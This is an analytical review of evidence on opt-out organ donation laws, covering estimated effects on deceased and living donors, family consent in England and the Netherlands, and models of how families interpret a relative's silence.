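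Dallacker and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of effects that seem possible before looking at the data, then shifts towards the values that fit the data best. They chose a very broad starting range, so the donor counts largely determine the result. Their model gives each country its own starting level and steady growth rate, and allows for the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. It then estimates how far, on average across all five countries, donor numbers moved above or below each country's expected path once the opt-out law was in force.

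The odds of donation were 1.67% lower after the switch. Because donors are a tiny fraction of the population, this means about 1.67% fewer donors. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true effect with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise, so it includes zero. A second version of the model, which let growth speed up or slow down after the switch, showed no sign that the law had gradually increased donation.

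The odds of donation rose by 2.69% a year regardless of the law, or about 30% over ten years. A researcher who compared a country's donor rate five years before a new law with its rate five years after could therefore find an increase of about 30% that the law didn't cause.

### What five countries can show

Dallacker and colleagues began with 39 countries that had opt-out laws by the end of 2019, but had to leave out 34 of them. They excluded 27 only because of a lack of data. Good international records start in about 1996, and 24 of the 39 countries had changed their laws before 1995. Italy, for instance, switched in 1967, but its first recorded figures are from 1993. In four other countries, doctors were already presuming consent before the law required it, so the date of the law did not mark a real change. Three countries had both problems. England and the Netherlands switched too late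 to be among the 39.

The five remaining countries are not a random sample. They exclude Belgium and Austria, where older studies found large increases. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors still need the family's agreement, so the result is weak evidence about strict opt-out. Argentina has more people than the other four combined, so it heavily influences the average. The model also estimates a single effect for all five, so a gain in one country could cancel a loss in another.

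The interval is also probably too narrow. The model treats everyone in a country as having the same small, independent chance of becoming a donor that year. Real donor numbers vary more than this, because a reorganised hospital network or a newspaper scandal affects many cases at once. The model also assumes steady growth, so if a country's growth was going to slow down anyway, its estimate would wrongly include the slowdown as an effect of the new law.

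Dallacker and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. It is about 160 to 1 in favour of a model in which the law has no effect. The rival model allowed for very large effects, such as a doubling of donor numbers, so the ratio is mostly evidence against effects of that size. It is much weaker evidence against a rise of 2% or 3%, which would still be worth having. In a country of 60 million people with 16 donors per million, a 3% rise means about 29 more donors a year.

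We should also expect a small effect if families decide, because the default then matters only when neither the dead person nor the family has expressed a preference. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis of different consent scenarios, which found that changing the default alone would affect at most 5% of opportunities to recover organs. Five countries are too few to detect such a small effect with any confidence, but enough to make it unlikely that the same law, introduced in the same way, typically raises donor numbers by a quarter.

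That conflicts with the review by Steffel and colleagues, who judged that the evidence favours opt-out. They collected 14 studies that compared countries and concluded that donation rates were "consistently" higher under opt-out, by roughly 30% on average. But in their own table, three of the 14 found no difference or an unreliable one, though two of these had mistakenly classed the United Kingdom as opt-out. Another compared a single hospital in Austria with a single hospital in the United States. Many of the rest analysed the same European countries over much the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

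Steffel and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the law, and they recommend investing in hospitals and supporting families alongside it. The two papers disagree more about how much the default increases donation than about what governments should do. Evidence from countries that switched deserves more weight on this question because it doesn't depend on Spain and Germany differing only in their laws. Opt-out countries tend to have more donors, but there is little evidence that changing the law gives a country more donors.

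### Six countries against eighteen

Dallacker and colleagues compared each country with its own past. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues also used countries that had not switched. They compared how donor rates changed from 2000 to 2023 in six countries that moved to opt-out between 2005 and 2021 and in 18 that kept opt-in throughout. They adjusted for national income and road deaths, and did the same analysis for living donors, who give a kidney or part of their liver while alive. Like Kessler and Roth's comparison of American states, this method assumes that rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel if no country had switched.

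Opt-out laws don't cover living donation, which supplies about 39% of the world's kidney transplants. The table gives the estimated change in annual donors per million people, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Country | Switched | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 (−2.08 to 0.73) | −3.83 (−13.45 to 5.79) |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22 (3.49 to 6.96) | −4.90 (−14.87 to 5.07) |
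| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92 (3.14 to 6.70) | −3.64 (−8.33 to 1.05) |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25 (−4.86 to −1.64) | −7.41 (−8.98 to −5.84) |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 (−0.30 to 3.52) | −2.20 (−3.76 to −0.65) |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 (−2.28 to 1.16) | −5.55 (−7.18 to −3.93) |
| Average | | +1.21 (−0.70 to 3.12) | −4.59 (−8.63 to −0.55) |

The average gain of 1.21 deceased donors is about 7%, and it could be due to chance. The interval runs from a loss of 4% to a gain of 19%, which includes both no effect and the 16% gain that Johnson and Goldstein estimated.

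The rows for single countries need caution because each estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened in that country after its switch. The estimated effect of opt-out is a gain of nearly five donors per million in Wales and a loss of more than three per million in England. England's law took effect in the first months of the pandemic, and O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024) note in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* that this makes its early impact hard to assess.

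### The cost in living donors

The fall of 4.59 living donors per million, or 29%, is larger than the gain of 1.21 deceased donors per million. Güntürkün and colleagues put the usual yield of a deceased donor at 1.5 to 1.8 kidneys, so the extra deceased donors would supply about two kidneys per million people, fewer than the four to five lost from living donors. Kidneys from living donors also tend to give patients better survival and quality of life, but a deceased donor may provide a heart, lungs and a liver.

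Living donation is rarer under opt-out. Arshad and colleagues found 4.8 living donors per million people in opt-out countries and 15.7 in opt-in ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2014) had found the same pattern across 48 countries in *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, although opt-out countries in their data still did 26% more kidney transplants in total. Other differences between countries could explain these results. Turkey and Saudi Arabia, for example, rely heavily on living donors because they have so few deceased ones.

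The evidence from countries that switched is better, but much of it comes from the pandemic years. In the table, the fall in living donors is statistically clear only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland, which all switched in 2020 or 2021. Hospitals postponed planned surgery during the pandemic, and living donation is planned surgery on a healthy person. The comparison with opt-in countries corrects for this only if the pandemic cut living donation there by as much. Güntürkün and colleagues repeated the analysis without the years 2020 to 2023 and found changes in the same direction. However, this leaves only Slovakia, Argentina and Wales, and the main analysis does not rule out no change in any of them.

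Sharif's yearly counts for Wales show how easily a choice of dates can mislead. Living donors fell from 55 in 2013–14 to 40 in 2017–18, a drop of 27%, compared with 9% in England, which still had opt-in. But the Welsh number had already fallen to 41 in 2014–15, before the law took effect. Deceased donors rose by 32% in Wales over the same four years, compared with 23% in England, and more than half of the Welsh rise also came before the law. Some people may have responded to advance publicity, but with numbers this small, much of the change is probably noise.

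### Why living donors might hold back

Güntürkün and colleagues think people see an opt-out law as having solved the shortage, and so feel less need to donate an organ themselves. They tested this in four studies, none of which involved a real donation.

The researchers first surveyed 435 people in Germany, which has an opt-in system, and Austria, which has an opt-out system. Participants were told that 36% of Germans were registered donors, or that 99.5% of Austrians were presumed donors. They then rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to donate to various people while alive. Austrians were between a third and half a point less willing to give to a friend, a distant relative, an acquaintance or a stranger. Willingness to give to close family did not differ. Austrians were also more likely to think that existing donors already met the need.

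Germans and Austrians may differ for other reasons, so the next study assigned people at random. Each of 1,721 participants imagined living in a country with opt-in or opt-out, where 15% or 85% of people were registered. With 85% registered, opt-out reduced willingness to donate to people outside the close family by about a quarter to a third of a point. With 15% registered, it had no clear effect. Opt-out seems to put people off when they also see a figure that makes organs sound plentiful, as the effective consent rate does.

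Giving people accurate information to correct false confidence about organ supply had little effect on their willingness to donate in two studies. In a study of 1,582 Germans, those who read about organ shortages were slightly more willing to donate to a stranger. The last experiment took place in Switzerland, where voters had approved opt-out in 2022 but the law was not yet in force. Some of the 1,225 participants read that opt-out would not solve the shortage. Their confidence that there would be enough organs fell by nearly half a point, but they were hardly any more willing to donate than people who had read a standard description. Güntürkün and colleagues report an indirect benefit through the change in beliefs, but they inferred it statistically rather than observing it directly.

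The experimental results also fit poorly with the 29% fall in living donation that they are meant to explain. In the experiments, opt-out discouraged altruistic gifts, meaning those to friends and strangers, but not gifts to close family. Yet Güntürkün and colleagues say that altruistic gifts made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20, and 7% in the United States in 2021. Even if every altruistic donor had withdrawn, living donation would have fallen by only a tenth. The official figures may leave out some gifts to friends and distant relatives, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

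Felder and Abbasi propose that the real supply of organs matters, rather than people's beliefs about it. Suppose a patient gains *u* from a new kidney, and a relative who cares about the patient to a degree *α*, between 0 and 1, would lose *l* by donating. If the patient has a probability *p* of getting a kidney from a deceased donor anyway, the relative will donate only when

*αu* − *l* ≥ *pαu*

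or in other words when *αu*(1 − *p*) is at least as large as *l*. As deceased donors become more common, *p* rises and fewer relatives pass the test. Doctors may reason in a similar way. Felder and Abbasi cite a Spanish survey in which 83.4% of patients on the waiting list had not heard from their doctors that living donation was an option.

Felder and Abbasi tested whether fewer living people donate kidneys when more are available from deceased donors. They needed something that changes the supply of deceased donors without otherwise affecting living ones, so they used deaths from accidents and violence. A country gets more organs in years with more of these deaths, and there is no obvious reason why the deaths would otherwise change how relatives of kidney patients feel about donating. Using data from 22 countries, they estimated that each additional kidney from a deceased donor leads to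 0.36 fewer living donations, or about one fewer for every three additional kidneys.

They then multiplied this figure, 0.36, by the number of extra deceased-donor kidneys in opt-out countries. After adjusting for health spending and religion, these countries had 6.9 more deceased-donor kidneys per million people and 5 fewer living-donor kidneys. The extra supply would displace about 2.5 living donations per million people, half of the shortfall. The 0.36 is a reasonable estimate of how much deceased donation displaces living donation. The 6.9 is much less secure because only the Netherlands changed its law during the period, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing different countries, and other differences between them could confound it.

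At the same rate of displacement, two extra kidneys per million in the countries that switched would mean about 0.7 fewer living donors, roughly a sixth of the 4.59 in the table. The rest must have some other cause, either people's beliefs, the pandemic or a flaw in the comparison. The two theories also differ on who holds back. Felder and Abbasi expect relatives to do so, while the experiments suggest it is everyone except close family. National statistics that separated the two groups would help settle this, but Güntürkün and colleagues know of no international database that does so.

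Estimates of the effect in Switzerland differ widely. Felder and Abbasi predict that opt-out will bring the country 39 more kidneys a year, after subtracting lost living donations. The average effects in the six countries that switched to opt-out would instead imply a loss of more than 20 a year. The first forecast assumes that Switzerland will come to resemble countries that have long had opt-out, but nothing in the record of the countries that switched makes that likely. The second assumes that the law caused the pandemic-era fall in living donors, which is also doubtful.

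## Do families treat a relative's silence as a wish to donate?

Under a soft opt-out law, a person who never recorded a decision usually becomes a donor only if the family agrees, so donation often depends on how relatives interpret that silence. England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out in mid-2020, and Jansen and colleagues compiled families' decisions since then. In both countries, fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the law presumed consent from the patient's silence.

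The Dutch register has an entry for every adult, and the 24% who never replied are listed as "No objection". Families generally supported donation when the patient had registered a yes, but they refused more than half the time when the entry read "No objection". When the patient had left the decision to relatives, the share who agreed ranged from 28% to 52%. Dutch law treats "No objection" as permission, but many relatives seem to treat it as leaving the decision to them, just as if the patient had delegated it.

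Between 2022 and 2025, about a fifth of potential donors in the Netherlands had a "No objection" entry. Staff obtained consent for about 36% of all potential donors in those years. If every family in the "No objection" group had agreed, the consent rate would have been at least 45%.

Silence is even more common among potential donors in England. In 2025, staff knew the registration status of 5,024 potential donors. Of these, 37% had signed up, 3% had opted out and 59% had registered no decision.

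### Falling consent in England

The table gives the share of approached families who agreed to donation, whatever the patient had recorded.

| Year | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 65% | 45% |
| 2018 | 67% | 44% |
| 2019 | 68% | 42% |
| 2020 (both laws change) | 69% | 48% |
| 2021 | 66% | 60% |
| 2022 | 62% | 60% |
| 2023 | 61% | 61% |
| 2024 | 59% | 59% |
| 2025 | 57% | 56% |

In England, consent rose for about a decade and peaked in the year of the opt-out law. It has fallen every year since, to its lowest level in more than ten years. People who warned that opt-out would backfire could cite this decline as evidence.

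The pandemic is an alternative explanation, since it reached England two months before the law took effect. O'Neill and colleagues report that England had 56.5% fewer eligible donors between April and June 2020 than in the same months of 2019. They also found that consent rates fell between spring 2019 and spring 2023 in all three British nations, from 68.3% to 63.2% in England, from 63.0% to 60.5% in Scotland and from 63.6% to 56.3% in Wales. They attribute the English fall to the pandemic because Wales had an opt-out law at both dates, so a change in the law can't explain the Welsh fall.

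Their comparison is weak, though, because Wales had fewer than 50 eligible donors in a quarter, so its fall of seven percentage points amounts to three or four families at most. The pandemic also doesn't explain the later fall well. If hospital disruption had been the main cause, the consent rate should have recovered as hospitals did, but in England it dropped another four points between 2023 and 2025.

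Falling trust in the health service fits the later years better. Jansen and colleagues cite YouGov polling in which 70% of respondents rated the NHS as good in 2020, whereas more than 60% have consistently rated it as bad since October 2022. They found a correlation of +0.73 between favourable opinion of the NHS and family consent. A link is plausible, since a family has to trust a hospital's account of a hopeless injury before it will discuss donation there. But the correlation adds little evidence, because almost anything that got steadily worse in Britain after 2020 would also correlate with family consent. Jansen and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

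O'Neill and colleagues also found that, towards the end of 2022, consent was 6.5 percentage points below its 2019 level for donation after circulatory death, but only 1.7 points below for donation after brain death. Before a circulatory-death donation, relatives have to accept that doctors should withdraw life support, so distrust of the hospital may matter more in those cases. A change in how the law treats silence ought to have affected both kinds of donation about equally.

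The overall consent rate, which counts every potential donor, fell much less, from 37.0% in 2017–2019 to 35.6% in 2022–2025. This is a relative fall of about 4%, which chance alone would rarely produce. It was smaller than the fall in the family rate because staff approached a larger share of families in the later period, roughly 60% compared with 56%, as calculated from the two rates. Some of the additional families may have been ones that staff would previously have judged unlikely to agree, which would lower the family rate even if nobody had changed their mind.

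England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019, 1,043 in 2020 and 1,207 in 2025. The official evaluation of the law concluded that deemed consent was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent. That seems the best reading of the evidence, although a small negative effect is hard to rule out. A large positive effect is much harder to defend, because something else would have had to cancel it and then lower consent by a further twelve points.

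Wales has had an opt-out law for longer, since December 2015, and publicized it for two years beforehand. An early evaluation found that consent rose after the law took effect, but that it rose by a similar amount in the rest of the United Kingdom, which still had opt-in. A later study by Madden and colleagues, with 33 months of follow-up, concluded that the law had raised consent. Any gain had disappeared by 2023.

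### Why the Dutch rate went up

Family consent in the Dutch column rises from under 50% to around 60% in a single year, mostly because registered refusals drop out of the calculation. Staff no longer approach many of the families of people who registered a refusal.

Before the law changed, about 18% of Dutch potential donors with a known status had registered a refusal. In 2022–2025 the figure was 38%.

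Of every 100 potential donors in the later period, about 38 had registered a no, and staff obtained consent for about 36. If staff approached only the other 62 families, the family consent rate would be about 58% (36 out of 62). The same calculation for 2017–2019, with 18 registered refusals and 34 consents, gives about 41%. Both results are close to the rates in the table. So a rise of roughly 17 points in the family consent rate corresponds to only two more consents per 100 potential donors.

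Jansen and colleagues' table of overall rates appears to have its two Dutch rows swapped, which makes consent seem to fall from 35.8% to 33.8%. Their yearly counts add up to 3,023 potential donors in 2017–2019, the total printed beside 33.8%, and 4,685 in 2022–2025, the total printed beside 35.8%. Overall consent therefore rose slightly, by a factor of 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.995 to 1.128). An increase that small could be due to chance.

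Potential donors in the Netherlands are also more likely than adults overall to have registered a no. In 2025, 39% of them had registered a no and 28% a yes, compared with 31% and 34% of all adults a few weeks later. Age may be part of the reason. Anyone who planned transplant services from the register would expect more willing donors than there are in intensive care units.

The number of Dutch donors did rise, to a record 360 in 2024, above the earlier peak of 269 in 2014. Jansen and colleagues give several reasons unrelated to silence. Donors who died by euthanasia increased from 13 in 2022 to 34 in 2025, hospitals began recovering hearts after circulatory death in 2021, and machines that preserve organs outside the body made more of them usable. There were also exceptionally many potential donors in 2024, even though deaths in intensive care were falling.

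### What relatives hear at the bedside

The government-commissioned evaluation of the English law helps explain why families give silence so little weight. Its researchers analysed hospital audits, surveyed and interviewed staff, and interviewed relatives whom staff had asked about donation. Many families knew little about how deceased donation works. They thought of themselves as the main decision-makers and did not see deemed consent as a choice their relative had made. Staff said the law had not made conversations with families any simpler.

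In their summary of the evaluation, McLaughlin and Mays blame the way the law was written. Parliament made it very soft to avoid any suggestion that the state was taking organs. The law was meant to respect both the dead person's decision and the family's right to override it, but they think it does neither. They add that the public is still far from seeing deemed consent as equal to a registered yes.

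The paperwork makes the confusion worse. Deemed consent covers common transplants such as kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs, but not rare or novel transplants, the use of tissue in certain advanced medicines, or research and training. Those uses need express consent, usually from a relative, and staff often don't yet know what the organs and tissues will be used for. So a nurse may tell a family that the law treats their mother as having agreed, then give them a form asking them to agree. The family will probably conclude that the decision is theirs.

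Staff also need relatives to answer questions about the patient's medical history, travel and habits so they can check that the organs are safe. If a family refuses to answer, donation can become very difficult, even where the law presumes consent.

Specialists disagree about what to do. McLaughlin and Mays want more public campaigns, clearer explanations of deemed consent and more staff training in how to apply it, so that relatives come to accept it as a legitimate route to donation. They also want decisions on the register to have more legal force. According to Jansen and colleagues, a working group set up by the health department and NHS Blood and Transplant wanted to keep the law, but in 2025 it advised staff not to bring it up with grieving families and to talk instead about what the patient valued. The group considered deemed consent too complicated for someone in acute grief, and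 worried that citing the law could provoke reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed.

Nobody seems to have tested the two approaches against each other. If the working group is right, though, it is best not to mention the opt-out law to families at the bedside, in which case the default can hardly be what persuades them.

The pandemic prevented in-person training for Dutch doctors on the new "No objection" entry, and an intensive care doctor might wait months or years for a first case. Jansen and colleagues cite a study by van Oosterhout and colleagues, who identified four ways Dutch clinicians handled a "Yes" or "No objection" entry, which differed in how much influence the family had over the outcome. The family's influence can therefore depend on which clinician is on duty, even when the entry is the same.

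Publicity gave relatives little evidence of the person's wishes either. Both governments ran deliberately neutral campaigns, and England's gave opting in and opting out equal prominence. Jansen and colleagues now regret this and would have preferred a clear message in favour of donation. Their regret is understandable, but if a government presses people to donate, those who dislike the idea may find it harder to object, and their families can then infer less from their silence.

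Spain has an 84% consent rate and no donor register, which suggests that a recorded wish is not essential for high consent. Spanish families may have known what their relatives wanted, or trusted the coordinators who asked them.

### How much silence can tell a family

Even a family that understood the law perfectly would learn little from silence. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a family thinks, before looking at any record, that there is a 60% chance the patient was willing to donate. Suppose also that they live under an opt-out law where people can register only an objection, and that 99% of willing people stay silent, as do 70% of unwilling people, who never get round to objecting or don't know they can. Out of 100 such patients, 60 are willing, and about 59 of them are silent. The other 40 are unwilling, and 28 of them are silent. The chance that a silent patient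 was willing is therefore 59 in 87, or about 68%, which is eight points higher than the family's first estimate.

Suppose half of willing people sign a yes, but only 1% of unwilling people do. If 60 of every 100 people are willing, that makes 30 willing signers and 0.4 unwilling ones, so a patient who signed has about a 99% chance of having been willing.

What matters is how much more often willing people produce the record than unwilling people do. In odds form,

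odds after seeing the record = odds before × (share of the willing with that record ÷ share of the unwilling with it)

The family begins with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that the relative wanted to donate. Silence multiplies those odds by 99/70, or about 1.4, while a signature multiplies them by 50.

Silence is weaker evidence of willingness in England than in this example, because people there can register a yes as well as a no, and a silent person has done neither. Many will have skipped the chance to say yes on an official form, since about 89% of opt-in registrations come through driving licence applications. Objecting takes more initiative, because people can do it only on the website or in the NHS App. The table uses the same invented numbers for each kind of record, assuming that 30% of unwilling people and 1% of willing people register an objection when they can.

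| What the family finds | Chance the patient was willing |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% |
| No signature, under opt-in | 43% |
| No objection, where people can only object | 68% |
| No entry, where people can sign up or object | 52% |
| A registered yes | 99% |
| A registered no | 5% |

When a register records both yes and no, silence lowers the family's estimate of the chance that their relative wanted to donate from 60% to 52%. Most willing people have already signed up, so those who stay silent are less likely to be willing than people in general.

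The assumption that 30% of unwilling people object is also high for England, where only about 3% of potential donors had registered an objection. Matching that rate in this example means assuming that only about 7% of unwilling people object. Silence then raises the family's estimate that their relative was willing to donate from 60% to just 61% if people can only object, and lowers it to 44% if they can also sign up. Relatives refuse in more than half of deemed-consent cases, but they are not obviously misreading the evidence.

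The starting estimate matters most in this calculation. A family that is 90% sure the patient was willing to donate will still be about 83% sure after finding no entry on the English-style register. Relatives may well have better evidence for their confidence than a register provides, such as something the patient once said over dinner or a long habit of giving blood, and the law's presumption adds almost nothing to what they know.

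### How strangers read a nudged choice

Experiments suggest that people reason roughly this way. In *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* (2018), Yiling Lin, Magda Osman and colleagues described a dead person who was on the donor register and asked participants how likely it was that this person had truly wished to donate. They ran three studies with Americans and Europeans, some from opt-in countries and some from opt-out countries. In each, they randomly assigned participants to one of four systems: opt-in, opt-out, mandated choice, or a mandatory system in which individuals have no choice about being listed.

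Lin and colleagues found that participants inferred a stronger wish to donate under opt-in and mandated choice than under opt-out and the mandatory system. This pattern held overall whichever country the participants came from, so people who grew up with opt-out apparently hadn't learned to read a listing as a yes. In Queen Mary University of London's *Opt-out organ donation register unlikely to increase number of donations*, Osman explains the result by saying that a free choice indicates what someone prefers, whereas a listing that nobody actively chose leaves it unclear whether the person wanted to donate.

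The doubt also extends to pensions. *A Critical Examination of Nudge on Theoretical and Ethical Grounds*, a thesis from the same university, reports two online questionnaires on organ donation and pension enrolment. In both cases, participants thought a choice made under a default was less likely than an active choice to reflect a person's true preference. Pension saving benefits the saver, so the doubt doesn't seem limited to defaults that require a sacrifice.

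Lin and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of an opt-out listing contributes to family vetoes. But their participants were judging a stranger from one piece of information. Real relatives know far more about the patient, and grief makes it much harder for them to weigh what they know. The experiments establish that a default makes a listing a weaker sign of a wish to donate. The link to vetoes in hospitals remains an inference, though a reasonable one given the Dutch and English refusals.

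When Kessler and Roth asked survey participants what next of kin should do, 38.1% favoured donation if the dead person had left an opt-in box blank, and 26.7% if the person had chosen "no" on a yes/no form. If the person had registered, 93% to 95% favoured it, and the form of the question made no difference.

Participants treated a blank box much more like a refusal than a consent. The result for a blank box was 11 percentage points above that for an explicit no and about 55 below that for an explicit yes. The study tested silence under opt-in, where silence counts against willingness, so the numbers don't transfer to an opt-out country.

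More than a quarter of participants thought the family should donate even when the dead person had explicitly refused. These participants can't have been relying on the dead person's wishes. They may have given more weight to the patients who needed the organs or thought the decision belongs to the living, and some may have answered a hypothetical question carelessly. A family's answer therefore depends on its own values as well as on how it interprets the relative's record.

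Kessler and Roth consider the lower figure a possible drawback of yes/no questions, since a clear refusal may discourage relatives who would otherwise have donated. A referee of their paper saw it as an advantage, because the family's decision then matches the dead person's wishes more often. Both are right about the effect, but they disagree about whether a donation the dead person did not want should count as a gain. With an optional opt-in box, people can avoid that question because the box doesn't record refusals.

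### When the family has less power to refuse

If families give a relative's silence so little weight, a government with an opt-out law could get more organs by taking the decision away from them. In *Opt In? Opt Out?*, Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026) examined whether this happens, using data they assembled on 94 countries across six continents and interviews with more than 160 people who work in organ procurement and donation.

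They used an event study, which lines up countries by the year each changed its law and tracks donation before and after the change. Opt-out laws were associated with more donation only where the state enforced them strictly and limited the family's power to veto. Weak opt-out laws, which let families refuse easily, were associated with negligible changes in donation or even declines. This agrees with the five-country analysis by Dallacker and colleagues, which found no average increase. At least three of those five countries left the decision with relatives.

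Under strict enforcement, as Chan and colleagues use the term, relatives who disagree may be able to go to court, but that is far harder than saying no to a nurse. In some cases surgeons might begin removing organs before anyone has told the family. The United States is at the other end of the scale. Chan and colleagues classify it as having "weak consent", meaning that relatives can often block donation even by someone who signed up. Kessler and Roth say that relatives rarely object in such cases.

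To explain the pattern, Chan and colleagues built a signalling game, a model in which one player's action reveals something about what that player wants and a second player responds. The first player is a potential donor, and the second is the family.

1. The law sets the default, either donor or non-donor.
2. While alive, the person can change the default by signing up under opt-in or objecting under opt-out. Doing so has a cost, which is low where it means ticking a box on a licence form and high where someone has to get a document notarised and file it.
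3. The person dies in a way that allows donation. The family looks at the record and combines it with what it already believed about the person's willingness.
4. The family decides. Authorising donation carries an emotional, moral or religious burden. Overturning the dead person's recorded or presumed consent also has a cost, which is low under a weak law and high under a strict one.

A simplified version of the family's decision shows how these parts interact. It uses invented numbers and is not the model's own algebra. Let *q* be the family's estimate of the chance that the person was willing, *w* how much the family cares about doing what the person wanted, *d* the burden of authorising donation and *k* the cost of overturning consent. If the family authorises, it bears *d* and also regrets the decision by *w* if the person was unwilling, which has probability 1 − *q*. If it refuses, it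 bears *k* and regrets the decision by *w* if the person was willing. Authorising is the better option when

*w*(2*q* − 1) + *k* ≥ *d*

This example uses *w* = 1, *d* = 0.4 and the values of *q* from the earlier example. Under opt-in, if the person has signed, *q* is 0.99 and the family authorises donation. If the person has not signed, *q* is 0.43, there is no consent to overturn, and the family refuses. About 30 of 100 potential donors donate.

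Under a weak opt-out law with *k* = 0, silence gives *q* = 0.68, so the left-hand side is 0.36. This is just below 0.4, so the family refuses. Nobody donates, because the law has replaced 30 signatures that convinced families with 87 silences that do not. If the law is strict, with *k* = 1, the left-hand side is 1.36 and all 87 silent people donate.

The swing from 0 to 87 donors is so extreme only because every family in the example is identical and *d* is set just above what silence can overcome. At *d* = 0.3, even the weak law would produce 87 donors. Real families differ, so a real country would fall somewhere in between. Most opt-out countries, like England, still let people sign up, so convincing signatures still exist there.

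In this example, the family puts the chance that the person was willing to donate at 68% under both opt-out laws. The strict law gets more donors by making it harder for relatives to refuse, without giving them any better reason to think the person was willing. Of its 87 donors, 28 did not want to donate. Under opt-in, almost every donor was willing, but the system missed 30 other willing people.

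The effort of registering also matters. If registering took no effort and everyone recorded their decision honestly, 60 people would sign up under opt-in and 40 would object under opt-out, so both laws would produce the same 60 donors. If registering were so hard that only one willing person in 20 signed up, opt-in would yield about three donors. A strict opt-out law would yield even more than 87, because fewer unwilling people would manage to object. Opt-out therefore adds the most donors when registering is hard and families have little say, which is also when it takes organs from the largest number of unwilling people.

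Chan and colleagues tested their predictions in a large laboratory experiment with one decision modelled on registering as a donor and another on acting as someone else's proxy. They compared opt-in with opt-out under weak and strict rules, low and high signalling costs, and different beliefs about the donor's willingness. Donation rates under opt-in were generally equal to or higher than those under opt-out, except when signalling was costly and the proxy had minimal power to veto, as the model predicts.

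The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can work, because the researchers controlled both the default and the veto. It can't show how strong the mechanism is in a hospital, where the proxy may be a grieving daughter deciding about her father's body. The participants' religion and their distrust of doctors also had little chance to affect the results.

The evidence from countries is more realistic but harder to interpret, because governments don't choose strict enforcement at random. A state willing to override families may also invest heavily in transplantation or face little public opposition, and either could raise donation by itself. Switches to strict opt-out are also rare, so the result for strict laws probably rests on a small number of countries. Chan and colleagues describe strict opt-out as increasingly uncommon and possibly no longer used, and all six countries in the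 separate comparison covering 2000 to 2023 began with soft laws.

Chan and colleagues have made their paper's wording more careful. In the May 2026 abstract, they wrote that presumed-consent laws "increase organ donation only when strictly enforced". By October, they wrote that the laws "are associated with increased organ donation" under those conditions, and they called the "negative effects" of weak laws negative "changes" instead.

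## Why do people stay with the default?

Psychologists have several explanations for why people stay with a default, and they imply different things about what the person wanted. Under an opt-out law, someone who never registered an objection may have meant to object but not got round to it, been content with the law, or never heard of it. The register looks the same in all three cases, so a family can't tell from it alone which was true of their relative.

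### Not knowing the rule

People who don't know what the default is can't be choosing it. *Public knowledge and attitudes towards consent policies for organ donation in Europe* (Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 60 studies from 15 countries, 19 of which tested whether people knew their own country's rule. In opt-in countries most people did, including 82% of Germans and about two-thirds of people in Northern Ireland. Only two of the studies tested the general public in an opt-out country. In France, which has presumed consent since 1976, 39% knew the rule. In Greece, fewer than 15% did in 2013, the year the country introduced its opt-out law.

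Germans may not have paid much more attention than the French. Someone who had never thought about organ donation would probably guess that surgeons need permission, which is correct in Germany but not in France.

Most of the other evidence from opt-out countries comes from students, whose awareness of the rule ranged from 16% in a Greek study to 88% in an Austrian one. Molina-Pérez and colleagues found that students, especially those in the health sciences, know more about the rule than other people do, so these surveys probably overestimate what the public knows. Interview studies also suggest that many people who say they know the rule don't understand it well.

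Later surveys of students found much the same. In *Presumed post-mortem donors* (2021), 36% of Portuguese students said they didn't know their country's opt-out law, but 60% didn't recognise that it treats everyone who hasn't objected as a potential donor. Asking people whether they know the law will therefore miss many who wrongly think they do. *Governance quality indicators for organ procurement policies*, which surveyed 2,006 students in seven countries, found considerable awareness in Austria and Belgium but not in Spain and Greece. *Attitudes of European students towards family decision-making* (2022) found that students in opt-out countries also had a weaker grasp of the family's legal role.

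England publicised its change of law, but many people still missed it. Boadu, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour*, analysed 45,439 survey responses collected between 2018 and 2022. On average, 58% of respondents knew about the change, but only 31% of those from minority ethnic groups did. These averages include surveys from before the law took effect, so awareness may have been higher afterwards. But in a separate series of surveys, the share of people who had come across any publicity about organ donation fell from 45% in June 2020 to 27% in October 2022.

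If someone stays silent because they don't know the rule, their silence isn't evidence of what they wanted. Publicity can reduce the problem. In Sweden, the share of young people who knew about the donor register and how to use it rose from 18% to 40% after two information campaigns. Ignorance can't explain default effects in experiments, though, because researchers tell participants the rule before asking them to choose.

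### Effort and postponement

Staying with a default takes no effort, whereas leaving it may mean filling in a form and, as Johnson and Goldstein point out, finding a stamp. That effort is small, but waiting another day also makes very little difference. The estimates of eligible deaths that Kessler and Roth cite imply that the average American has roughly a one-in-three-million chance of dying on any given day in a way that allows donation. Putting off registration until tomorrow will therefore always seem acceptable, and a person can keep doing so for decades.

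Car insurance gives a rough idea of how much the paperwork matters. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a full right to sue for pain and suffering and a cheaper policy that limited this right. Johnson and Goldstein report that 70% of drivers had the full right in Pennsylvania, where it was the default, compared with 21% in New Jersey, where it was not. When psychologists gave people the same choice in a study and varied the default, 53% chose the full right when it was the default and 23% when it was not. The gap was 49 percentage points in real life and 30 in the study. If paperwork were the only difference between the two situations, it would account for about two-fifths of the real gap. The drivers were also spending their own money and lived in different states, but paperwork seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

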